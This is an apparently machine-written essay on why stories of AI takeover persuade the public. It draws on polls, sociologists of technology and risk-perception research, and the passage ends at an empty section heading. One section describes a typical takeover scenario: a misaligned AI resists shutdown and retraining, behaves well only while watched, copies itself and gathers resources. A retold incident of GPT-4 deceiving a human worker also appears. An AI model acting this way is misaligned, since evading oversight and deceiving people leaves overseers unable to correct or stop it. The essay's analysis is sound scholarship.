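# Why stories of AI catastrophe persuade people who feel they are losing control of technology

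## The claim and the terms it uses

Since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and might even kill everyone. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. The same year an open letter called for a six-month pause in training, and a public statement ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Most people kept worrying about more concrete things, such as losing their jobs, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Then in September 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a similar warning, and this time the public paid attention. By the end of the month 73% of American adults were very or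 somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said its reporters had heard similar warnings from industry figures for years, but that the tone and timing of this one "struck a nerve". It is not obvious why this warning affected people more than the earlier ones.

In 2023, more than four in ten of both liberals and conservatives in the United States were already concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. We therefore need to explain both why people find the warning believable and why it moved many more of them in 2026 than before.

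Some sociologists, risk researchers and commentators argue that stories of AI takeover persuade people because they extend a feeling many already have, that technology is beyond their control.

### Four steps from a feeling to a political issue

Spelled out, the account is a causal chain:

1. People already feel that they have lost control of technology. A majority of Americans, for instance, told Pew Research Center that they have little or no control over the use of AI in their own lives.
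2. This feeling makes uncontrollable risks seem larger. Risk researchers speak of "dread", a group of qualities that go together in people's minds: the hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Someone who feels powerless over AI has already granted it one or two of these.
3. A story in which machines take over fits the feeling, and gains credibility from the fit. The usual term is resonance, the degree to which a message matches what an audience has experienced and the stories it already knows.
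4. Belief spreads, through conversation and through the media, and politicians take it up.

The chain has no single author, but the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) comes close to stating it in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*. He asks why Coxon's warning reached the mainstream when AI executives had said similar things in 2023. He thinks the companies had less money behind them then, and listeners could dismiss their bosses as eccentrics. Since then the products have spread, and people have learned more about how the companies behave, the harms AI has already done and the physical impact of the data centers. Merchant expects the fear of extinction to help fuel a movement against the technology companies, although he does not share it.

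In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball suggests more cautiously that Coxon's posts may have been the final straw amid growing unease about the speed of AI and its effects on people's lives.

These suggestions leave open how much the feeling of losing control contributes to belief in AI catastrophe. In a strong version of the account, few people would believe in an AI takeover if they did not already feel powerless. In a weak version, the feeling only leads people to take seriously sooner a warning they might have believed anyway. Evidence for the weak version is much easier to find, but it does not support the strong one.

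The claim also includes the order of the steps. If politicians pick up the story before the public does, the fourth step may help cause the others instead of following from them. At least one politician picked it up early. *AI going rogue?*, a review of the research literature on the subject by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023.

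*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a related explanation that doesn't involve control. It starts from a general appetite for stories of apocalypse, which companies and commentators have found they can use to win attention. Their warnings then reinforce one another. If this were the whole explanation, people who feel firmly in control of their lives should find these stories as appealing as anyone else does.

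### What happens in a takeover scenario

A takeover scenario is a story in which AI systems escape human direction and gain lasting power over people, in the extreme case causing human extinction. The details vary a lot, but a typical scenario goes roughly as follows.

In a typical story of AI catastrophe, a company builds an AI system that is better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research. The system pursues a different goal from the one its makers intended, which researchers call being misaligned. Whatever its goal is, the system is less likely to reach it if people switch it off or retrain it, so preventing them from doing so is useful even if it hates no one. It therefore behaves well while people are watching. It copies itself onto machines its makers do not control, acquires money and computing power, and perhaps designs a more capable successor. By the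 time people notice, they can no longer stop it. In some versions everyone dies, because people were an obstacle or because the system used up something they needed. In others humanity survives but never again decides anything important.

Some scenarios lack this moment of seizure. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts the conventional stories, in which AI systems take control quickly, with a newer group about gradual disempowerment. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people first as workers and then as decision-makers, and also comes to produce much of the culture and run much of the state. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any machine rebelling, and at some point people have no practical way to regain control of them. In Kasirzadeh's version, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate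 until society is too weak to withstand the next shock. Jedlička doubts both versions, largely because they picture societies that move toward disaster without much resistance.

The slow stories are borderline cases under this definition, but they are worth considering because survey questions rarely separate them from the fast ones. A person who told Quinnipiac's interviewers that AI might threaten human survival could have been thinking of a rogue machine, a long decline, or a terrorist using a chatbot.

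A mixed group of people put forward takeover scenarios. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, set out theirs in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, treat human extinction as a serious possibility. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter, and the Center for AI Safety organized the statement that followed it. Some warnings also come from people at AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and staff such as Coxon.

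Academics also disagree about whether the idea is sound. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. They found many bold claims with little support, and almost nothing about the chips, money and institutions that such an AI would depend on. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out the books, blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place. Their criticism of the journal literature at that time is fair, but they didn't test the strongest argument anyone has made for the risk.

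### Three meanings of "losing control"

The phrase "losing control" is confusing here because it can refer to an event, a feeling or a political fact.

Loss of control of AI, the event that the takeover scenarios describe, happens when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Opinion polls can't show whether it has happened in a particular case, because that depends on the computers and the people who run them.

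Even specialists use the term loosely. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, losing control of an AI system is different from losing the ability to get what one wants from the world. If faulty software cut off a city's food deliveries, the residents would lose control of something very important to them, though no machine would have gained power over them. Chin and colleagues add that writers often assume losing control of AI systems would lead to the wider loss, without making clear how.

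Felt loss of control is a person's sense that forces they cannot influence make the decisions that affect their life. People can have this feeling about different things. Pew asked about the use of AI in a person's own life. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a nationally representative British survey on whether people could influence AI more generally. Respondents felt that they had no control over its development, and they blamed the power of corporations or government, or said that technology follows its own course.

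A feeling of losing control can have effects whether or not it is accurate. Jedlička illustrates this with a standard example from sociology. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a healthy bank fails.

Citizens' actual lack of influence over companies and governments is a separate problem, a matter of votes, laws, ownership and money. It would exist even if every AI system did exactly what its owner told it to do. Merchant considers it the real problem and argues that people should worry less about AI than about the corporations that profit from deploying it. Many Americans seem to lean the same way. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

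People's sense of control over technology, their actual say over it, and engineers' control of the systems they build can easily differ. A town's residents may feel powerless, with good reason, because they had no say over the data center on its outskirts, even though the engineers inside can shut down any model they like. A laboratory could also lose track of what its system is doing while the public is confident and the government is responsive.

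The sociological account depends on people moving from one meaning of "out of control" to another. They start by feeling that they have no say over technology or the companies that make it, and come to believe that soon nobody will have a say over the machines. This step is fairly natural, since "AI is out of control" can describe either an industry or a robot uprising, but we need evidence to know whether people actually take it.

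### Other explanations for the same belief

The account has rivals. Four of them deserve a proper test, and each would lead one to expect something different.

The simplest explanation is that people respond to arguments. The case that AI could take over includes reasoning that a newcomer can follow in a minute. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 catalogue of the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, includes the argument that once AI is vastly more powerful than people, people can no longer contest the outcome. If such arguments are what persuade people, those who hear them should change their minds more than those who do not, and their sense of control over technology should make little difference.

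People may also be relying on expert testimony. Most people cannot check claims about what happens inside an AI laboratory, so they listen to those who work there. Ball thinks this deference is widespread, and regrets it. The writer Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, defends a version of it in which belief should depend on who is speaking and how often they have been right. He writes that he listened to the skeptics for years but now trusts the people warning of catastrophe because they have better predicted AI's progress.

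A third possibility is that real incidents have frightened people. Merchant himself mentions a stream of headlines in 2026 about AI models going rogue, and Axios reports that Washington was already rattled by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If so, concern should rise after such incidents and fade in quiet periods. But most people hear about an incident only through someone's retelling. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep robots out. The story drew gasps, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls it "wildly misleading".

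The last possible cause is fiction. Films and novels had depicted machines turning on their makers for decades before any company sold a chatbot, and two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* attribute the public's fear to this kind of culture. The evidence from news coverage is mixed. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found that the share of AI articles voicing a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s, but that the association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. If fiction is the main cause, belief should be most common among people who know those stories best.

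One popular explanation does not belong on this list. Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction advertises the power of the product, whether or not the speaker is sincere. That may help explain why companies tolerate or even encourage such warnings, but not why a listener who dislikes the companies and has nothing to buy from them would believe one.

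Several of these causes may apply at once, and the feeling of losing control could strengthen any of them. For example, a person who distrusts the industry might pay special attention to an insider who quits.

Explaining why people believe something does not, by itself, settle whether it is true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is openly skeptical about technological doom, and lists nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming as predicted ends of the world that have not arrived. It still grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the trend.

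## Why people feel that technology is out of their control

The complaint that technology has escaped human control is much older than AI. Between the 1950s and 1990, Jacques Ellul, Langdon Winner, Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens developed detailed explanations of it, with looms, railroads, bombers and nuclear reactors in mind. They disagree about what has escaped control, and therefore about who ought to feel powerless, so we can check their explanations to some extent against current polls.

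### How one invention leads to the next

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sweeping explanation in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). The book is about "technique", by which he meant every method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible. Technique includes double-entry bookkeeping and police procedures as well as spinning machines.

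Ellul's simplest example comes from the textile trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves then invented the spinning jenny, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a mechanical loom to use it up. Ellul traces the effects beyond textiles. Factories full of machines needed planning and capital, which led to new kinds of banks and companies. Workers crowded into cities and were miserable there, so town planning and mass entertainment followed. Somebody had to coordinate all this, so the state developed its own administrative and police techniques.

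No one in this story sets out to build an industrial civilization. Each person solves the problem in front of them, and the solution upsets something else. Ellul concludes that people cannot keep the techniques they like and drop the rest, because each supports the others. He also thought people had already lost control of technology. In his later book *The Technological System* (1980), he wrote that technology was no longer just the main influence on society but had "become a system".

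The textile story explains well how one bottleneck leads to another, but a shortage of yarn only makes a spinning machine profitable. Somebody still has to invent it and pay for it, and the law has to permit it. Ellul's larger claim is hard to test because he discounts the evidence that might count against it. Where countries still differ in their way of life, he says the differences are unimportant. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar and an early critic of Ellul, attributed his pessimism to his having been "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper", according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. The remark is an unfair personal attack, but it implies a prediction that people who build technology should feel in control of it.

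### Changing the goal to suit the system

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner describes how governments come under pressure to support systems that everybody depends on. Suppose a country builds a power grid to light its homes. Once hospitals and factories rely on it too, its operators need more fuel, land, money and favorable laws. Officials of any party will provide them, because refusing would mean blackouts. Winner calls this pressure the technological imperative.

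The other pressure, which he calls reverse adaptation, leads people to adjust their aims to fit the means they already have. One of his examples is "the endless crusade for a new manned bomber", a project that has become a goal in itself. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had noticed the same reversal. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes, he says that things people once valued for themselves become worthwhile only if they help achieve something else, while know-how becomes an ultimate value.

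Neither pressure requires a conspiracy, or even a class of experts. Winner thinks any intelligent person in power, given accurate information about the state of the system, would make roughly the same decision, and that ordinary voters would too once they thought about jobs and the supply of goods. This makes his theory a better explanation of the feeling than Ellul's. When a new government approves the same pipeline as the last one, a citizen's vote seems to have made no difference, even though nobody cheated.

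### Hazards that nobody answers for

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He says industrial societies used to argue mainly about how to share out wealth, but as they grow richer, they argue more about how to share out the dangers that progress itself produces. Radiation and pesticide residues spread beyond the factory, and because people can't see or smell them, they need a scientist to tell them whether they are at risk.

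Beck's main point is about the courts, insurers and regulators that ought to deal with this. They developed to handle accidents with a known place, a known cause and a calculable cost. If ten plants release the same chemical, no patient can prove which of them caused the illness. Every plant may have followed the rules, and nobody is held responsible, which Beck called organized irresponsibility. He also argued that researchers and managers make many of the decisions that change people's lives most, and that parliaments get involved afterward, when only the side effects are left to regulate.

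The British sociologist Anthony Giddens is less gloomy. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he compares modern life to riding a juggernaut, a huge engine that people can steer together to some extent but that may escape their control. Much of the ride is pleasant, and people get through it by trusting what he calls expert systems, the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organize their surroundings. For example, he climbs the stairs in his house without fear, although he knows little about how they were built.

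Nobody has time to learn engineering, medicine and banking, so people have to take much of it on trust, and mostly this works. When it fails, they have no skill of their own to fall back on. Giddens doesn't expect more knowledge to give people full control either, because what they learn about society changes how they behave, which changes the society they were trying to steer. On his account, people should be at ease with most technology most of the time, but feel helpless when something reminds them how much they take on trust.

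### Whether firms and governments made the choices

Critics often object that writers like these blame technology for decisions made by people with money and power. Such a writer might blame the loom for the closing of a workshop, for example, when it was the owner who decided to close it. The objection is strongest against Ellul and barely applies to Beck, who says plainly whose decisions he has in mind.

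Winner himself raises the Marxist objection that his technological imperatives are really "footprints of ruling class power", because people in control can arrange matters so skillfully that their own interests look like necessities. In a later essay, he describes a more general version, which holds that social forces determine technology much as they determine welfare policy or taxation.

He replies in the book that a change of ownership makes less difference than one might expect, because whoever is in charge will have to take approximately the same steps to maintain and extend the systems society depends on. His main example is Lenin, who wanted to abolish class society and put workers in control. Once in power, Lenin put electrification first and urged Russia to study the Taylor system, an American method of timing and standardizing factory work, even though he considered it a refined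 form of exploitation.

This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a revolution would settle the matter, but it does not show that Lenin had no alternative. Another of Winner's examples supports his critics. As he was writing, it came out that the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation had paid officials in Japan and the Netherlands millions of dollars in bribes to buy its planes. Winner remarks that nobody listening to the earlier debates would have suspected it. What seems necessary to the public may look different to someone who knows about the bribes.

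Societies do sometimes refuse a technology. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never operated. Winner's theory allows for such cases because he offers it as a supplement to explanations based on interests and class. In that modest form it seems right about infrastructure politics, but it is no longer a theory of technology out of control.

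A clerk whose employer installs new software has no say in it, whether technology follows its own course or the finance department made the decision. The clerk's explanation still matters, because someone who blames the finance department can join a union or vote for regulation, while someone who thinks technology follows its own course is already partway to accepting a story in which machines run things. The British respondents in *Scary Robots* gave both kinds of explanation.

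### What Americans say about their control over AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how much control they had over whether AI was part of their lives (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Of these, 57% said not much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. While 61% wanted more control, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had.

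The feeling had not grown over the previous year. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 59% felt they had little or no control, which is within sampling error of the later result. Over the same period, more people had heard a lot about AI, and the share wanting more control rose by six points. One year is a short time, but so far Americans seem to have become less content with their lack of control rather than more aware of it.

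Pew also tested something close to Watson-Watt's prediction. In 2024 it put the same question to 1,013 AI experts, found through the programs of 21 conferences. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of them said they had little or no control over AI in their own lives. Experts in private companies were as likely to say so as experts in universities. So expertise reduces the feeling a little, but much less than one would expect if the feeling came from ignorance, which is consistent with Ellul's and Winner's arguments.

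Yet only 15% of the same experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 51% of the public, according to the main report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These answers represent only the experts who replied, and the published totals do not show whether the worried experts were also the ones who felt powerless. But since 46% felt they had little control over AI and only 15% were mainly worried about it, many must have felt the lack of control without being mainly worried.

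Medicine is a good example of Giddens's expert systems because patients already take so much on trust. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the survey, 53% said they had little or no say in whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care. While 21% were comfortable with the say they had, 63% wanted more. Yet 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and only 16% said that one had.

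Many of these people must be describing their position as patients rather than an experience with a machine. If the clinic adopted AI, nobody would ask them, and they might never find out. This also explains why 72% consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them when it uses AI, and why more than half want to know even when AI only schedules the appointment.

Pew found that White adults (60%) were more likely to report little or no say than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic adults (40%), which suggests that the feeling isn't simply a product of social disadvantage. Pew doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps people who expect an institution to consult them are more likely to notice when it doesn't.

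Americans do not expect much help from the authorities either. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. For companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly the figure was 59% in both years. Lack of trust can make a hazard seem larger in its own right, but what interests us here is how the totals hide a reversal between the parties:

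| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Democrats' answers shifted by twenty points in one direction and Republicans' by nine in the other, which should not have happened if people were reacting only to the force of technology. The question measured confidence in government, which is not quite the same as a sense of personal control. But the shift suggests that a good part of what people say about AI and control is about who is in charge, as the critics of Ellul and Winner would expect.

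Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI weakens human skills and connections. Another 17%, or about one in ten American adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. The example Pew gives for this concern comes from a man in his sixties who expected society to regulate the technology too slowly and did not mention machines disobeying people.

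Company executives share some of this unease, so it isn't limited to people without power. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 86% of the business leaders surveyed thought full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. More than half feared that competitors would benefit from models trained on their company's data. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers like them to companies and employers.

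### Wanting control and giving up on it

Many Americans felt a similar lack of control over their personal data years before chatbots. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), by Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper, tested companies' claim that people are happy to trade their data for discounts and free services. In a telephone survey of about 1,500 American adults, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it.

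Turow and colleagues called this resignation. A resigned person clicks "accept" because refusing seems pointless, and an observer who sees only the click will mistake it for consent. Draper and Turow later argued that companies encourage resignation, for example with privacy policies that hardly anyone can read. If they are right, the feeling comes at least partly from business decisions, not just from the complexity of modern life.

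Pew found much the same with AI. In the 2025 survey, 73% of adults were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks, although most felt they had little control over it. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and about half used chatbots anyway. Using a technology is therefore poor evidence that someone feels in control of it.

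Resignation may also reinforce itself. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that people who believe AI destroys more jobs than it creates become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in debates about future technology. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes the link as causal and notes that it exists even though AI has so far had a limited effect on employment. People who withdraw from those debates will have less influence over the outcome, so their sense of having no say becomes more accurate.

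### An experiment on AI in government

None of these surveys can show that AI causes the feeling, because people may have already felt powerless and said so when a pollster mentioned AI. The best test so far is a British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025). The researchers recruited participants through the online panel Prolific, matched the sample to the British population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analyzed the answers of 1,198 people.

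Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government service might work, one about tax returns, one about welfare benefits, and one about whether to release a defendant on bail. For each service, chance decided which of five versions the person read. In the human version officials did the work, slowly and with mistakes. In the beneficial version an AI system did it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the benefits and then added a problem:

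- Dependency: the agency had lost so much human expertise that it could no longer check the AI or do without it.
- Contestability: citizens had great difficulty in challenging a decision.
- Assessability: nobody outside the manufacturer knew how the system reached its decisions.

After each description, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements, both beginning "In this country", measured a feeling of losing control: "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The other two measured trust in the government, one to always act in citizens' best interests and the other to make quick and good decisions.

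The averages across the three services were as follows:

| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The second row shows that reading about an AI system that worked well raised trust by half a point, but also raised people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People apparently thought better of the government but felt more removed from its decisions. The sense of lost control rose by 0.43 points for bail, 0.35 for tax and only 0.23 for welfare, though the welfare result may be due to chance (p = 0.056).

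A pre-test with another 301 people suggests why. Those who read the beneficial version agreed more than readers of the human version that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, by 0.81 points on the same kind of scale. They also thought it harder to scrutinize how the government reaches its decisions. The description had mentioned neither problem, so the readers must have thought of both themselves. People see a useful system and infer that the state will come to depend on it, which is close to what Winner would expect.

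The increase in trust deserves slightly less weight. Half of the trust measure is about quick decisions, and the beneficial version describes a faster service, so some increase was almost certain. The increase in people's sense of losing control has no such easy explanation, and it is more impressive because it occurred even though human officials were portrayed unflatteringly.

In the versions with problems, the overlap between the texts and the questions has the opposite effect. Felt loss of control rose from 4.14 to 5.43 when the text mentioned dependency. But that text also describes the agency as "at the mercy of the AI system", and the tax version of the contestability text mentions decisions by "an anonymous machine" shortly before the question about "anonymous forces". To some extent, participants were only confirming that they had understood what they read. Many may also have answered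 for the imaginary country in the description rather than for Britain.

Wuttke and colleagues also measured the feeling of lost control only minutes after people read the text, so we don't know how long it lasts. They had no version in which the government used ordinary software or handed the work to a private contractor. Either might have had the same effect, in which case the cause would be delegation in general rather than AI in particular. And even in the version where officials did everything by hand, British participants' average score was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, toward feeling a loss of control.

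*Balancing automation and discretion* (2026) describes a smaller study that came closer to real use. In it, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to apply for social housing. The decision was made by an AI system alone, by an AI system under human supervision, or by a person with AI advice. The ratings did not differ significantly between these arrangements, but with so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect. In interviews, people said they wanted a human who could really intervene, a chance to explain their circumstances before the decision, and a way to appeal afterward.

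The British experiment gives fairly good evidence that merely reading about AI in government can make people feel some loss of control, even if the AI does its job well. Wuttke and colleagues did not test whether that feeling makes people believe in an AI takeover. A person can resent a tax office that nobody can argue with and still think the idea of rogue machines is silly. When the Foundation for American Innovation's pollster had voters choose between worrying about AI disrupting the economy and worrying about it escaping human control, they leaned toward the economy.

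## How lack of control makes a risk seem larger

A person can feel powerless over AI and still think the danger is small, so the account works only if the feeling makes the danger seem larger. The main reason to expect that it does is half a century of research on other hazards, especially nuclear power.

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr published an article in *Science* on how much danger people accept from technology. He estimated the risk of death per hour from activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electricity, and compared it with a rough estimate of the benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those that others imposed on them. A skier can stay off a steep slope, but a family living near a power station has to rely on the people who run it.

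Starr assumed that the risks a society lives with are roughly the ones it has decided to accept. But people may also live with a danger because they haven't heard of it or can't afford to avoid it, so a group of psychologists in Oregon asked people directly.

### Nine ratings and two dimensions

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, such as bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and some of their husbands. One group judged how risky each item was, and another judged how beneficial it was. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

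Averaging the answers gives a table with 30 rows and nine columns. Many of the columns resemble one another, because people usually consider the hazards they take on voluntarily to be well known and controllable too. Factor analysis replaces the nine columns with a few weighted sums that keep as much as possible of the differences between hazards.

Two weighted sums were enough to summarize the ratings. The first, which the researchers called dread risk, gave most weight to whether a hazard is catastrophic, fatal and dreaded at gut level. The second, which they called unknown risk, gave most weight to whether the hazard is new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Fox-Glassman and Weber recount in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) that later studies grouped lack of control with dread. The method only finds which ratings correlate, and the researchers chose the names.

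Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) includes a map of 81 hazards along two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople considered it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Unknown risk mattered less to both judgments.

According to *Rating the Risks*, an earlier report by the same group, experts' judgments, by contrast, closely followed the number of deaths a technology causes each year and had no relation to any of the nine qualities. Experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the League members, who ranked it the riskiest of 30 items. Much of this disagreement was about how many people a nuclear accident could kill. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study had estimated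 3,300 immediate deaths in the worst credible accident.

### Cars, nuclear power and an AI takeover

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. People's ranking of the hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83). The table below gives their average ratings for motor vehicles and nuclear power. Nobody in these studies rated an AI takeover, so the last column only illustrates where the features of the story would probably place it.

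| Quality (7 = fully applies) | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | AI takeover (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involuntary | 3.04 | 5.08 | High, since people who never use AI share the danger |
| Delayed | 2.23 | 4.39 | High for a slow decline, low for a sudden seizure |
| Unknown to those exposed | 2.14 | 3.59 | High |
| Unknown to science | 2.15 | 2.47 | High, since specialists disagree |
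| Controllable by one's own skill | 4.41 | 2.19 | Close to 1 |
| Old and familiar | 5.70 | 3.73 | Low, though the story itself is old |
| Kills many people at once | 4.10 | 5.97 | Close to 7 if it ends in extinction |
| Dreaded at gut level | 2.56 | 5.28 | Unclear without asking people |
| Fatal | 4.68 | 5.71 | Close to 7 if it ends in extinction, lower if people survive |

Cars are a familiar danger that most drivers believe they can do something about. Nuclear power scores higher on dread and is less well understood. An AI takeover would probably score even higher on dread and be even less well understood.

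Some of these placements are true by definition, however, such as rating a story in which machines gain lasting power over everyone as uncontrollable. Most of the ratings also describe the nature of a hazard, not its probability. An alien invasion would score near the top of most rows too, yet few people worry about one.

The closest measurement so far comes from an Italian study of digital hazards. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven hazards on much the same qualities. Generative AI was the only one to combine high dread with high unknown risk, yet participants considered it and ordinary web browsing the least risky of the seven, well below malware and identity theft. The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so participants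 were not rating an AI takeover. Still, their answers show that a hazard can score high on both dread and unknown risk without people considering it very risky.

One reason may be that people find AI useful, which the two dimensions leave out. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's views of AI more than fears about safety or harm did.

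### How much control matters

In the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published for 30 items, perceived risk has a correlation of about 0.86 with how likely a mishap is to be fatal and about 0.67 with gut-level dread. Its correlation with controllability is only about −0.16, and it nearly disappears without nuclear power.

The individual items help show why. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, although they thought a careful person could do a fair amount to stay safe (4.92 out of 7). They considered commercial flights almost as uncontrollable as nuclear power, yet less risky than cars. *Rating the Risks* had already found that dread, deadliness and people's own estimates of the number of deaths could predict laypeople's risk judgments almost perfectly without including controllability.

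This result counts against the claim that lack of control makes a risk seem larger, but doesn't refute it. Hazards that people can't control also tend to be dreaded (a correlation of 0.70) and to kill many people at once (0.63), so control may have an indirect effect. The list also includes several things, such as smoking, that people choose freely and know to be deadly, which would hide a moderate effect. The question covered only whether someone could avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence, whereas Pew's questions about AI were about having a say in its use.

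Lack of control is not always grouped with dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analyzed what Americans thought of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected the largest data set of this kind, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. They found one dominant dimension and several minor ones, and being new or unknown was associated with the dominant dimension at least as strongly as with the second. So someone who feels powerless over AI sees in it one of the qualities that often accompany dread, but need not see the others.

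The link with regulation is also less settled than Slovic's review suggests. In the 1978 study, the riskier an item seemed, the more participants wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups). In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, which could be due to chance. People rated nuclear power riskier than cars, but they wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer and nuclear power less than three times safer. Perhaps they could more easily imagine a safer car. The question may also have confused them, since one group wanted skiing to be twelve times safer.

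For AI, at least, perceived risk is strongly linked to support for restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for banning advanced AI. It remained the best predictor of both after controlling for age, gender, politics, trust and other characteristics.

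### From average hazards to individual people

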